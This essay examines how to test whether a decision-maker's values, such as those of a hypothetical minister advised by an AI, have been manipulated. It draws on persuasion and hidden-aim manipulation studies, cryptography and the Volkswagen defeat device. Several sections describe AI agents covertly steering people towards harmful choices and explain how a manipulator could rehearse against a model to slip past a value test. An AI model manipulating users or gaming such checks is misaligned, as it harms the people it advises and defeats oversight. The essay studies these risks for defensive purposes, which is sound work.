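# Secret and Published Tests for Detecting Manipulated Values

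## What a test for manipulated values is and who would try to defeat it

A value test is a procedure for detecting whether manipulation has changed the values of a decision-maker, which may be a person or an AI system. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits the decision-maker's judgement, so changes that come from learning something or hearing a fair argument do not count. Interest in these tests has grown as more people take daily advice from AI systems, some of which now argue more persuasively than trained human debaters.

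A hypothetical finance minister has relied on an AI adviser for a year. It drafts her briefings, and she discusses most decisions with it before making them. When she took office, she was wary of public debt and thought the state should honour its pension promises at almost any cost. Now she favours heavy long-term borrowing and describes the pension promises as one claim among many. She sincerely tells colleagues who have noticed the change that she has read more and thought harder. That may be true, since ministers ought to learn on the job. Alternatively, the adviser may have given her a year of agreeable, slightly one-sided arguments without anyone intending it. Or a bank, a foreign government or the company that runs the adviser may have deliberately brought about the change. These explanations look much the same from outside, and they may look the same to her.

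Nobody has yet validated a test that would tell them apart. It is also unclear whether the tester would have to keep the whole test secret or only the particular questions. Evidence has to come from fields that have already tried secrecy, publication or a mixture of the two, such as ciphers, car emissions tests, audits, exams, bank supervision and the screening of officials.

### Accidental and deliberate corruption of values

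The distinction between accidental and deliberate manipulation of values comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and writer on AI safety, who argued in 2018 that they are separate problems and that researchers were neglecting both.

The accidental problem is that human values may share a known weakness of machine-learning systems. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can make absurd mistakes on a picture that someone has altered very slightly in the right places (an adversarial example), or on scenes unlike those it trained on. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. They make sense within a limited range of situations, and beyond it the answers people get from them may be noise. An AI system that sincerely tried to help could move people out of that range. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could keep up, or search for what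 they most want and instead find inputs that make their judgement fail. If a user asked for a moral argument, the system might produce one that was wrong and extremely convincing.

Deliberate manipulation becomes a problem once many people have AI systems that serve them. Each person then has a reason to use those systems to manipulate other people's values, even where the victims lose more than the manipulator gains. Dai claimed an asymmetry between attack and defence. A manipulator can easily check whether an attempt has worked, because the minister either signs the borrowing plan or does not, and AI systems learn well when success is easy to check. A defender has no comparable signal, because nobody can say exactly where useful argument stops and manipulation starts. The minister could refuse all outside contact, but then she would stop learning anything. Dai added that the contest favours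 people who are already certain of some simple creed, since in their own view they lose nothing by blocking every message that might change their minds.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that people have explicit reasoning as well as gut reactions, and should be able to use it to notice a trick, since it has worked in environments nothing like those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But Dai said that both can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or that people can be so confident in one that they override the other. Dai suggested cults and Nazism as cases where human manipulators had already got past this safeguard, and expected AI systems to put more pressure on it. The critic agreed on balance, but still thought the case against careful reasoning was less clear than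 the case against snap judgement.

Another reader asked what it could mean for someone's values to be wrong when they can only be measured against those same values. Dai had no definition, only an intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others, and that one learned in childhood about familiar situations is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A tester can largely avoid this dispute, because the test is about how the minister's values changed, not whether her views on debt are correct. But her answers to questions show what she values now and give very little evidence of how she came to value it.

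The most hopeful reply came from a fellow researcher, who argued in a later exchange that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. A defender with an equally capable AI system could therefore predict the effect of each message and, over many messages, would notice that the errors kept leaning the same way. Dai had in mind an attack that imitates a normal conversation about right and wrong but hides an error that neither the target nor the target's AI system can find. The researcher conceded that a defender facing this attack may be unable to tell a slanted selection from a good argument that happens to point one way, because the defender sees only the message the attacker picked and not the innocent alternatives. The minister is in an even worse position, since the AI system she would naturally use to check her messages is the one under suspicion.

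### How far AI systems can move people

AI systems now out-persuade even expert humans in a single text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, members of the public shifted participants' ratings by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, after choosing the topics and spending eight paid hours on research, with the chance to win up to £1,000. The AI systems beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points. The debaters then practised against the AI system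 and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This gives some support to Dai's asymmetry. Making many claims is not deceptive in itself, and some participants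 will have learned true things from them. The measured shift therefore includes both learning and being misled, and the people who shifted were poor at telling the two apart.

Two other experiments come closer to the minister's situation, because the AI system had a hidden aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to work through hypothetical purchases or emotional conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral agent, some to an agent with a hidden aim, and some to an agent with both a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. In the purchases, people shifted towards a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the hidden-aim agent and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. (These figures are from the results section; the abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8.) In the emotional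 conflicts, the rates were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. Adding the psychological tactics did not increase these rates. Of the people who discussed purchases with the hidden-aim agent, 86.8 per cent found it helpful.

The larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), is from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and compared it with one-sided information cards. One task was to divide a pretend sum between a safe fund and a risky one. When the model was instructed to manipulate people, 65 per cent of those who had initially preferred the fund it wasn't promoting switched to the one it was, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the cards. The odds of switching were 3.44 times as high with the model as with the cards. The corresponding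 odds ratio was 2.10 for opinions on public policy and 1.42 for health supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues also tried giving the model a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate. In the policy conversations, the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic fell from 30.3 to 8.8 per cent, but the model changed minds about as often. With the health supplements, this version did no better than the cards, and did worse on one measure. An AI system's ability to steer people evidently depends a good deal on the subject.

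These experiments measured opinions and choices, nearly always within the same session, and none shows a lasting change of values. The best evidence on durability is a follow-up in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of the AI systems had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. This is limited reassurance about the minister, because she has had hundreds of conversations rather than a single one of a quarter of an hour. The researchers leave to future work whether repetition sustains these effects or lets them build up.

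### Why test the person and not the conversation

The evidence so far suggests that reading a year of transcripts for signs of manipulation would be an unreliable way to check on the minister. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from an AI model, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, and asked them to rate a relevant belief before and after. They then compared nine scores from existing automated detectors with how much each person's belief had moved. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.137.

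The detectors were designed to spot manipulative language, and they may do that well. But people can be unmoved by a conversation full of such language and still be swayed a long way by gentle steering that a detector would miss. Models did better when Shen and colleagues gave them the transcript and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.46, but the predictions were still off by an average of 14 to 17 points out of 100, which is far too inaccurate for a judgement about one minister.

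Live warnings work better, but only with access to the manipulator's plan, which a real manipulator would never give. In an experiment with 488 people, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, flagged an AI agent's manipulative tactics on screen during the conversation. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the agent's goal, compared with 15.3 for people who saw no flags. The researchers based the flags on a plan they had the agent write before each reply. They had first tried a classifier that read only the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was barely above chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points with or without the flags, so a tester would learn very little from the minister's certainty.

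A transcript is evidence of what somebody tried, but someone has to examine the minister to find out whether it worked.

### What a value test could consist of

The simplest version uses dilemmas and a baseline, meaning a record of the test-taker's values from before the suspected manipulation. The minister would work through a few dozen hard choices when she took office. For example, if tax revenue fell short, would she cut pensions by two per cent or issue a bond that her successors would repay over thirty years, and how large would the cut have to be before she switched? Every few months she would face new versions of the same choices, and the tester would score how far her answers had moved and in which direction. Giving the same dilemmas to colleagues who do not use the adviser would help, because a recession or a war shifts everybody's views on debt.

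A baseline also picks up honest changes of mind. Dai raised a version of this worry about automated filters that flag anything an uncompromised person would be unlikely to say. People whose views developed in an unexpected direction would come under suspicion and learn to keep quiet, and in time people could change their minds only in ways the filter predicted. A large change in the minister's scores is therefore a reason to look further, but treating it as a finding of manipulation would be reckless.

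Consistency checks are one way to look further. The tester presents the same dilemma in two wordings, or keeps the facts fixed and changes who profits. If the minister has come to believe that long-term borrowing is sound, she should think so whether the lender is the bank behind her adviser or its competitor. Someone who has learned a general lesson tends to apply it generally, whereas a manipulator needs to change only what serves a particular purpose. People can be inconsistent without being manipulated, so here too the useful comparison is with how consistent she used to be.

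Both of these methods rely on what the minister tells the tester. A tester can avoid this by observing choices with real stakes. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues included small choices of this kind. After the conversation, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their pay to a campaign group, and they learned only at the end that the group was fictitious. In the policy task, the manipulative model clearly raised the odds of signing, by about a third, but its effect on donations was small enough to be due to chance. Opinions and actions can therefore differ, and a test that covered only one of them would miss something. For a minister, the test might examine which bids she accepts and which warnings from her own officials she overrules.

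### The test-taker who fakes and the manipulator who shapes

Suppose first that the minister knows her loyalties have changed and wants to hide it. She is like a job applicant filling in a personality questionnaire, who can see which answers the employer would like. To pass, she must either learn the dilemmas in advance or remember her former self well enough to imitate her consistently. Surprise makes this harder. So do choices that require sacrifice, because she has to keep acting against her present aims for as long as anyone might be watching.

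Now suppose that she has no idea anything has happened. She answers every question truthfully, so even a perfect lie detector would not catch her. If the test also misses the change, that is because the manipulator (the person, state or AI system that set out to change her values) shaped her so that her honest answers would pass. Someone who knew the test's items (its individual questions) could build a model that imitates the minister's responses, try many lines of conversation on it, discard those that change its answers about pensions, and keep those that shift only the bond decision. The models in the experiment by Shen and colleagues predicted belief change only roughly, so such a rehearsal would have been crude with those systems, though there is no obvious reason why it should stay crude.

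Both opponents exploit Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people optimise for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in the economy tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The minister's answers about pensions are a fair guide to her values as long as nobody is selecting her conversations for their effect on those answers. Once somebody is, her values can change while her answers stay the same. Gaming a test means improving the result without improving what the test is supposed to measure, and the sincere minister does not know that her test is being gamed.

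A fully published test would sharpen Dai's asymmetry. A manipulator can already check whether the minister signs the plan, and the published test would also let her check in advance whether it would detect her manipulation.

The two opponents can overlap. An adviser might warn a sincere minister that suspicious colleagues will ask why she changed her mind, and give her good reasons to offer them. She would then repeat a coached answer that she believes.

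### Six things a tester can hide

Secrecy is the natural response to gaming, but a tester has several separate things to be secret about.

1. That testing exists at all. If the minister does not know that anyone tests ministers, she has no reason to prepare. A test whose subject does not know it is happening is a covert test.
2. When it happens. She knows that a test will come during her term, and has no date to rehearse for.
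3. The method: whether the tester uses dilemmas, consistency checks, observed choices or something she has not thought of.
4. The items, meaning the particular dilemmas, and the pool from which the tester draws them. These leak easily. If she takes the test on her office computer, or talks it over with her adviser that evening, the adviser has them.
5. The scoring. She may see every question and still not know which answers count, or how much movement sets off an inquiry.
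6. The result. As long as it stays confidential, a manipulator cannot find out whether a given approach got through and so cannot improve on it by trial and error.

A tester can hide any one of these without hiding the rest, and they do not all hinder the same opponent. An unknown date makes the test harder for a minister who is faking her values, because she must keep up the act all year, but it makes little difference to one who believes what she says. Unknown items hinder both. A faker cannot memorise answers to them, and a manipulator who cannot predict which dilemmas will come up has to leave nearly all of the minister's values unchanged, which limits how much there is to gain. A government could therefore use a secret draw, in which it announces that it tests ministers, publishes the method and the scoring rule, and hides only the test date and which dilemmas it will draw. This resembles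 Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-established rule in cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

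## Ciphers: a public method and a secret key

In 1883, the French army was thinking of replacing its codebook, a dictionary that turned words and phrases into numbers and protected messages only while the enemy had no copy. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, set six requirements for its replacement in *La cryptographie militaire*. The enemy should be unable to break the system in practice, even if it was breakable in mathematical theory. The system should not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Its users should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. The system also had to suit the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to operate, and be simple.

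The key is the small piece of information, such as an agreed word, that determines how the method scrambles a particular message. Kerckhoffs objected to keeping the rest of the system (the tables, dictionaries and machines) secret, because too many people had to hold it. He saw no need to suspect clerks of treachery, since any officer with a codebook might lose it in battle. The army could therefore trust only its top commanders with a codebook, although their subordinates needed to write in secret too. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Lérida and Mequinenza.

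An army that loses a key only has to agree on a new word, whereas one that loses a codebook has to compile, print and distribute another. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who quote the rule about secrecy often forget the one about replacing keys. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential but easy to overrate, because in the confusion of a long campaign the keys might not get changed. Until they were, an enemy who had worked out one message could instantly read every other message sent with the same key.

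He also expected open methods to become better ones. He wanted the army to accept only a system that it could teach openly in its military schools and let neighbouring countries copy. He thought officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give keys away. The war ministry had already discovered by accident how weak one of its ciphers was. A coded dispatch arrived one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish War, while the head of the cipher office was away, and the minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key. The son deciphered it in a few hours.

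Cryptographers now invite such attacks before they adopt a cipher. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the American standards agency NIST runs multi-round competitions in which every candidate has a fully public description and anyone may try to break it. The paper contrasts this with the early history of anonymised data, when organisations released files such as Netflix viewing histories, believing nobody could identify the people in them, and researchers then did so. Others had raised doubts years earlier, but the owners of the data took the risk seriously only after somebody demonstrated an attack. A government with a secret value test could easily make the same mistake and believe the test works because it has let nobody try to beat it.

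Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but it does not require them to publish it. A tester could design a value test that would still work if published and keep it secret anyway, but would then lose the benefit of outside criticism.

### Why a long random key protects a known cipher

A general wants to send the order HOLD using Julius Caesar's cipher. He moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. Only 25 keys change the message, so an enemy who knows the method can try them all in a few minutes and stop at the one that produces a word.

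A scrambled alphabet, in which each letter stands for some other letter, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys but is hardly any safer. Kerckhoffs solved one by hand to show why. About one in five letters in French is an E, so he took B, the most common letter in his example, to be E. The group BOB then had to be *été*, and the single letter before it had to be *a*. A few more steps gave him the sentence "Il a été difficile de lire ses lettres". This attack usually needs only one line of text, because the scrambling leaves the patterns of the language intact.

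Now the general draws a separate random number for each letter. For HOLD he draws 16, 2, 25 and 9. He moves H forward 16 places to X, O forward 2 to Q, L forward 25 to K (carrying on from A after Z) and D forward 9 to M. The enemy intercepts XQKM and knows how the method works. But the numbers 18, 5, 6 and 8 would have turned FLEE into the same four letters, and each of the 456,976 possible four-letter messages has a set of numbers that does this. All the sets are equally likely, so the enemy learns nothing except the length of the order. This protection is perfect as long as the general never reuses the numbers.

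A key as long as the message is inconvenient, so most modern ciphers use a short key for a long message. A key of 128 random zeros and ones has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would take about ten billion billion years to get through them all. An attacker might still find a shortcut that avoids trying every key. Cryptographers generally cannot prove that no shortcut exists, so their confidence in a cipher depends on how many capable people have looked for one and failed.

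A good key is therefore chosen at random, so that the enemy cannot guess it, and from so many possible keys that the enemy cannot try them all. Its users can replace it after a leak. As long as the key stays secret, an enemy who knows everything else still cannot read the messages.

### What would serve as the key in a value test

The obvious candidate for the secret key is the random draw of items, but it gives less protection than the number of possible draws suggests. If a tester publishes a pool of 1,000 dilemmas and has a computer pick 40 at random for each sitting, there are about 5.6 × 10⁷¹ possible tests, far more than a 128-bit cipher has keys. But partial preparation for the test brings partial success, whereas a modern cipher produces gibberish if a single digit of the key is wrong. Someone who has rehearsed 900 of the dilemmas can expect to meet about 36 of them among her 40,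 without guessing anything about the draw. To prepare for every possible test, she only has to work through 1,000 dilemmas, and she may have an AI system to coach her.

The draw does restrict a manipulator who wants her honest answers to look normal. If the manipulation has changed her answers to 200 of the dilemmas, the chance that a draw of 40 misses all of them is about 1 in 9,000. If it has changed only ten, the draw misses them all about two times in three. A random draw that finds no changed answers is therefore strong evidence against a broad change of values but weak evidence against a narrow one. A bank that wants one borrowing plan signed may need only a narrow change.

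Replacing the items after a leak is also hard. Drawing again from the old pool is easy, but if the pool was supposed to be secret and has leaked, somebody has to write new dilemmas and check that they measure the same thing. The tester then lacks a baseline for them. A new cipher key can be unrelated to the old one, but the minister's answers to a new dilemma are hard to interpret unless the tester knows how she would have answered before the suspected manipulation, and by then it is too late to ask her. The tester could put several hundred dilemmas to her when she takes office and use them up slowly, but she would then have seen them all, and her adviser might have too. Otherwise the tester has to estimate her earlier answers from those of similar people, which adds error to an already inexact comparison.

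The date is easier to manage. The tester can pick it at random and pick another if it leaks. But a four-year term has only about 1,000 working days, and a minister who is ready every day doesn't need to guess the date.

Scoring weights are the easiest thing to replace. A tester could announce that the test combines dilemmas, consistency checks and observed choices, then draw the weight of each part at random after the minister has finished. The possible combinations are endless, but they make a difference only if the minister does better on some parts than on others, since a minister who shows no change on any part scores zero under every set of weights. With random weights, the least informative part will also sometimes count most.

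### The test-taker who needs no key

A test could use all these devices and still lack a key in the cryptographer's sense. A cipher relies on a task that seems too hard for anybody, reading the message without the key, and no comparable task is known for value tests. If test-takers can answer every possible dilemma as an unmanipulated person would, they can pass without knowing which ones the tester will draw.

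In a school exam this does no harm, because a pupil who can answer every possible question about algebra knows algebra. A test of values is different, because the minister can know what she would have said about pensions four years ago without still caring about them. She might remember it imperfectly, and an AI system that had read all her old speeches might remember it better. Nobody has shown that such imitation is hard in the way that breaking a good cipher is.

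Hall and colleagues find a related difference when they ask which lessons from computer security apply to AI. Developers train and judge AI systems by metrics, and a metric that everyone knows is subject to Goodhart's law. Full disclosure can therefore make a system less useful for its purpose, and they know of no good parallel in security research. Publishing a cipher doesn't make it work less well for its honest users, whereas publishing a value test could make it less informative, even if it contained no mistake, because more people would prepare for it. Hall and colleagues do not conclude that developers should hide their metrics, since outsiders looking for bias, for instance, have to know what a system is optimising.

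### What secrecy can add

Hall and colleagues accept that the idea behind security by obscurity, meaning protection that depends on the enemy not knowing how a system works, is correct in a technical sense, despite its bad name among security researchers. If a designer uses the best available protections and also conceals the design, attackers have to work out how the system works before they can look for a weakness. The encyclopedia article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives a wartime example. British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine were held up because they did not know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors, even though the wiring was a fixed part of the machine and not part of the key. The objection is to relying on such obstacles, and Hall and colleagues add that concealment tends to weaken the design itself over time, because fewer people find its faults.

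The case for secrecy is stronger for metrics than for ciphers. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists secrecy among several ways to stop people from gaming a measure. People who do not know the measure cannot aim at it, and if they understand the goal behind it, they may pursue that instead. Secrecy works best when the purpose is to measure people rather than motivate them, and when they do not need to see their results. A value test meets both conditions, because nobody wants the minister to work on her score and there are good reasons not to tell her adviser what it was.

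However, Manheim points out that people infer a hidden measure from the rewards that follow it, and that repeated use makes this easier. Officials who run the system may also reveal the secret, especially if they are judged by the results. If a value test ended careers, each dismissal would give colleagues evidence of what it measured, since they would ask what the dismissed official had said or done. A secret measure is therefore most useful the first time, and the tester should change it afterwards. Changing it is only a partial remedy. *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier working paper by Manheim (2018), noted that pupils who know which types of question usually come up in school tests have an unfair advantage, even when the questions are new. The working paper also observed that a measure is harder to hide when people have to sit a test for it. Observed choices would be easier to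 conceal than dilemmas, because the minister makes them anyway.

Manheim also suggests randomising the weights of known components, or choosing part of the measure only after people have acted. Both make gaming less rewarding but can look unfair. Choosing afterwards is riskier for a test of officials, because whoever chooses could pick a measure that an opponent would fail. To prevent this, Manheim proposes fixing the randomising procedure in advance and running it at the end. A government could publish the rule for drawing the weights before the minister answers, and let outsiders watch the draw. She still wouldn't know the weights until after she had answered, and nobody could choose them to get a particular result.

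### Who finds the flaw first

The case against obscurity long rested on the experience of security professionals. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) now state it mathematically, using a game that models who examines a system and what they do with their findings.

The players are hackers, whom Park and Park call hats. Good hats report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and bad hats exploit it or sell it. In the simplest version there are two hats and two systems. The open system costs nothing to examine, while the closed one costs *k*. Each hat chooses one system or neither, without knowing the other's choice, type or skill. A hat wins a system by finding the first flaw in it. A hat who is alone on a system always wins it, and if both choose the same system, the more skilful hat has the better chance. Skill follows the same distribution among good and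 bad hats, but a win is worth more to a bad hat (*V*<sub>B</sub>) than to a good one (*V*<sub>G</sub>), because stealing data or selling the flaw usually brings in more than the reward for reporting it.

The closed system is attractive because it may have less competition. A hat will pay to examine it if the gain in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of a win, exceeds *k*. Suppose *k* is 1 and a win is worth 2 to a good hat and 10 to a bad one. The good hat pays only if the closed system raises its chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points, while the bad hat pays if the increase is more than 10 points. When the increase is between those two thresholds, bad hats choose the closed system and good hats of the same skill choose the open one. Park and Park prove that whenever *V*<sub>B</sub> is at least twice *k*, if somebody has won, the winner is more likely to be a bad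 hat in a closed system than in an open one.

That result covers only systems in which somebody finds a flaw, so a closed system might still be safer overall because nobody bothers with it. Park and Park address this possibility by adding more players. Their larger models have an uncertain number of hats, and the final version also has many systems. The hats' motivation varies and tends to be higher among the bad ones. As the expected number of hats grows, somebody almost certainly wins every system. If that number is large enough and very high motivation is sufficiently more common among bad hats, any closed system is more likely than any open one to be won by a bad hat, and less likely to be won by a good one.

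The number of hats this takes depends on how different the two types are. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits for a population in which one hat in five is bad. When a win was worth twice as much to the average bad hat as to the average good one, between 6 and 28 hats were enough, depending on the cost of entry and how much skill mattered. When the averages were nearly equal (2 and 1.9), the limits ranged from 15 to 4,303.

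Some of these assumptions would easily hold for a value test. A manipulator would gain far more from controlling a finance minister than a researcher gains from a publication. Secrecy would make the test harder to study, but manipulators could still learn about it from people who had taken it or from officials who had changed jobs.

It is much less certain that there would be enough good hats. Millions of people use the same software, and many have a reason to look for its flaws, whereas a test for the ministers of one country might interest only a few academics. The hats might also differ in skill, because a foreign government or an AI company could put far more resources into the problem than a university department. Park and Park deliberately gave both types the same skills, and say that differences could strengthen or weaken their result.

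Another weak point is that the proofs require at least some good hats to be able to examine open systems at no cost. Anybody can read a published method, but to find out whether people can beat a value test, a researcher has to recruit volunteers, try to change or disguise their values, and test them again. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues needed thousands of participants each. If examination has a small cost for everybody, the result for very large numbers of hats may not hold, although Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer under realistic conditions.

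A tester could improve matters by paying the good hats. Hall and colleagues describe software companies that offer bounties for reported flaws, and a common practice of telling the owner privately and publishing only after a delay to allow time for a repair. A government could hire researchers on the same terms to coach volunteers against its test. In the game, this raises the value of a win for good hats and lowers their costs. But the game ends when somebody finds a flaw. A software owner can usually then repair it, while a tester may not be able to. If the researchers found that a well-coached volunteer could imitate her former self on any set of dilemmas, that would be important to know, but drawing a new set would not fix the problem.

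## Diesel emissions: a published test that cars could recognise

To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For years the main evidence came from a published laboratory test. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the driven wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed series of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust. One such series, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.8 kilometres. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the speeds and conditions are public so that an independent party can run the test openly and fairly, but this also means that every manufacturer knows exactly what its car will have to do.

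In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. They concluded that a car that met a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, would not attract enough buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles used in emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

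### How the software told a test from a journey

Under American law, such software is a defeat device, which means anything that weakens the emission controls in conditions a driver could reasonably expect, with exceptions such as starting the engine. Contag and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's defeat device operated by reading the engine computer's code, where it was called the "acoustic condition".

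The software treated each drive as a possible test until something ruled that out. It mainly compared the distance the car had travelled since setting off, and the time taken, with stored profiles, many of which closely matched official test cycles. Once the car had strayed outside all of them, the software switched to its road settings. Versions from 2005 had no profiles, but some from 2007 had five and some from 2009 had seven. Mistaking a journey for a test only made the car run cleaner for a while, but failing to recognise a test could have exposed the scheme.

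In 2014 the engineers added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since a car on rollers doesn't need steering. Contag and colleagues found this check in Volkswagen Passat software from December of that year. The profiles in that month's software fitted as many as 17 known test cycles from several parts of the world. The number did not exceed eight in any other month they sampled.

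### What three cars emitted on the road

The gap was exposed when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tried to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It expected cars built to the stricter American limits to prove this, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, which tested three cars in spring 2013 with portable instruments that measured the exhaust while the cars were being driven.

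*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) did not name the cars, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Average nitrogen oxides (grams per kilometre) | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
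|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Motorway near Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens passed comfortably in the laboratory. On the road, Vehicle A averaged 14 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and Vehicle B 8 to 19 times. The road tests should if anything have produced lower emissions, because they began with a warm engine, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. Faulty instruments did not explain the difference, because when the team ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's own on Vehicle B, the nitrogen oxide readings were within about 10 per cent of each other. Vehicle C was close to the limit everywhere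 except on the mountain road, which showed that a diesel car could be fairly clean in ordinary traffic.

Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and confined their conclusions to those three. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst, or settings that conserved the fluid the catalyst needs, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that neither Volkswagen had a fault.

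American regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. Employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems. They also told regulators that a software update would improve durability and emissions, when in fact it contained the steering-wheel check. The company's engineers admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015. The road measurements had shown that something was wrong but not why. Somebody who found that a minister's decisions did not match her answers on a value test would not know why either, and could expect equally plausible explanations.

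As a routine check, the EPA chose a few dozen cars already on the market each year, some at random, for further laboratory tests, which had shown no problem. Random selection is a kind of secret draw, but it was useless here because every car selected could recognise the test.

### Hiding the test or making it resemble ordinary driving

On 25 September 2015, a week after the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen, the agency's compliance director wrote to all manufacturers. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told them to expect additional tests to find defeat devices, "using driving cycles and conditions that may reasonably be expected" in normal use. He did not name any cycles in the short letter. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, reported it as a move to on-road testing, although Bunker did not mention roads. He warned only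 that testing might take longer and put more miles on the cars.

Existing regulations already allowed the EPA to do this. Bunker announced that the EPA would do so and repeated the criterion, but did not say which cycles it would use. This was close to the secret draw described earlier, and it was fairly easy to defend, because a manufacturer whose car is clean in normal use has no reason to care which normal conditions the EPA picks.

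Using the extra tests, EPA staff at the agency's laboratory in Michigan soon discovered undisclosed software in diesel vehicles made by Fiat Chrysler. The government's complaint, which EPA announced in May 2017, covered nearly 104,000 vehicles and alleged that their emission controls worked less well in some normal driving than in the federal tests. The company settled the alleged violations in January 2019, according to EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*. This is good evidence that unfamiliar test cycles can expose a car that has passed the familiar ones, but it doesn't show how many other cars went undetected or how many manufacturers removed similar software after reading the letter.

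The European Union relied more on making tests realistic than on surprising manufacturers. Even before the scandal, a European Commission working group was preparing to add on-road tests to type approval, the procedure a model must pass before it goes on sale. ICCT (2014) obtained most of its European data from members of that group, and its analysis of 15 diesel cars covered 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. The EU made on-road tests compulsory for new models from September 2017. The rules are public and specify, among other things, the mix of town, country and motorway driving and the permitted temperature range. Traffic, weather and the exact route still vary between tests.

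Europe had good reason to change. ICCT (2015) found that real-world emissions contradicted the results of European type approval, and ICCT (2019) identified several likely defeat devices in two Mercedes models, which controlled nitrogen oxides best under the conditions of the official test. On-road measurement had also already exposed Volkswagen. As part of its American settlement, the company had to test its own cars with the same kind of portable equipment.

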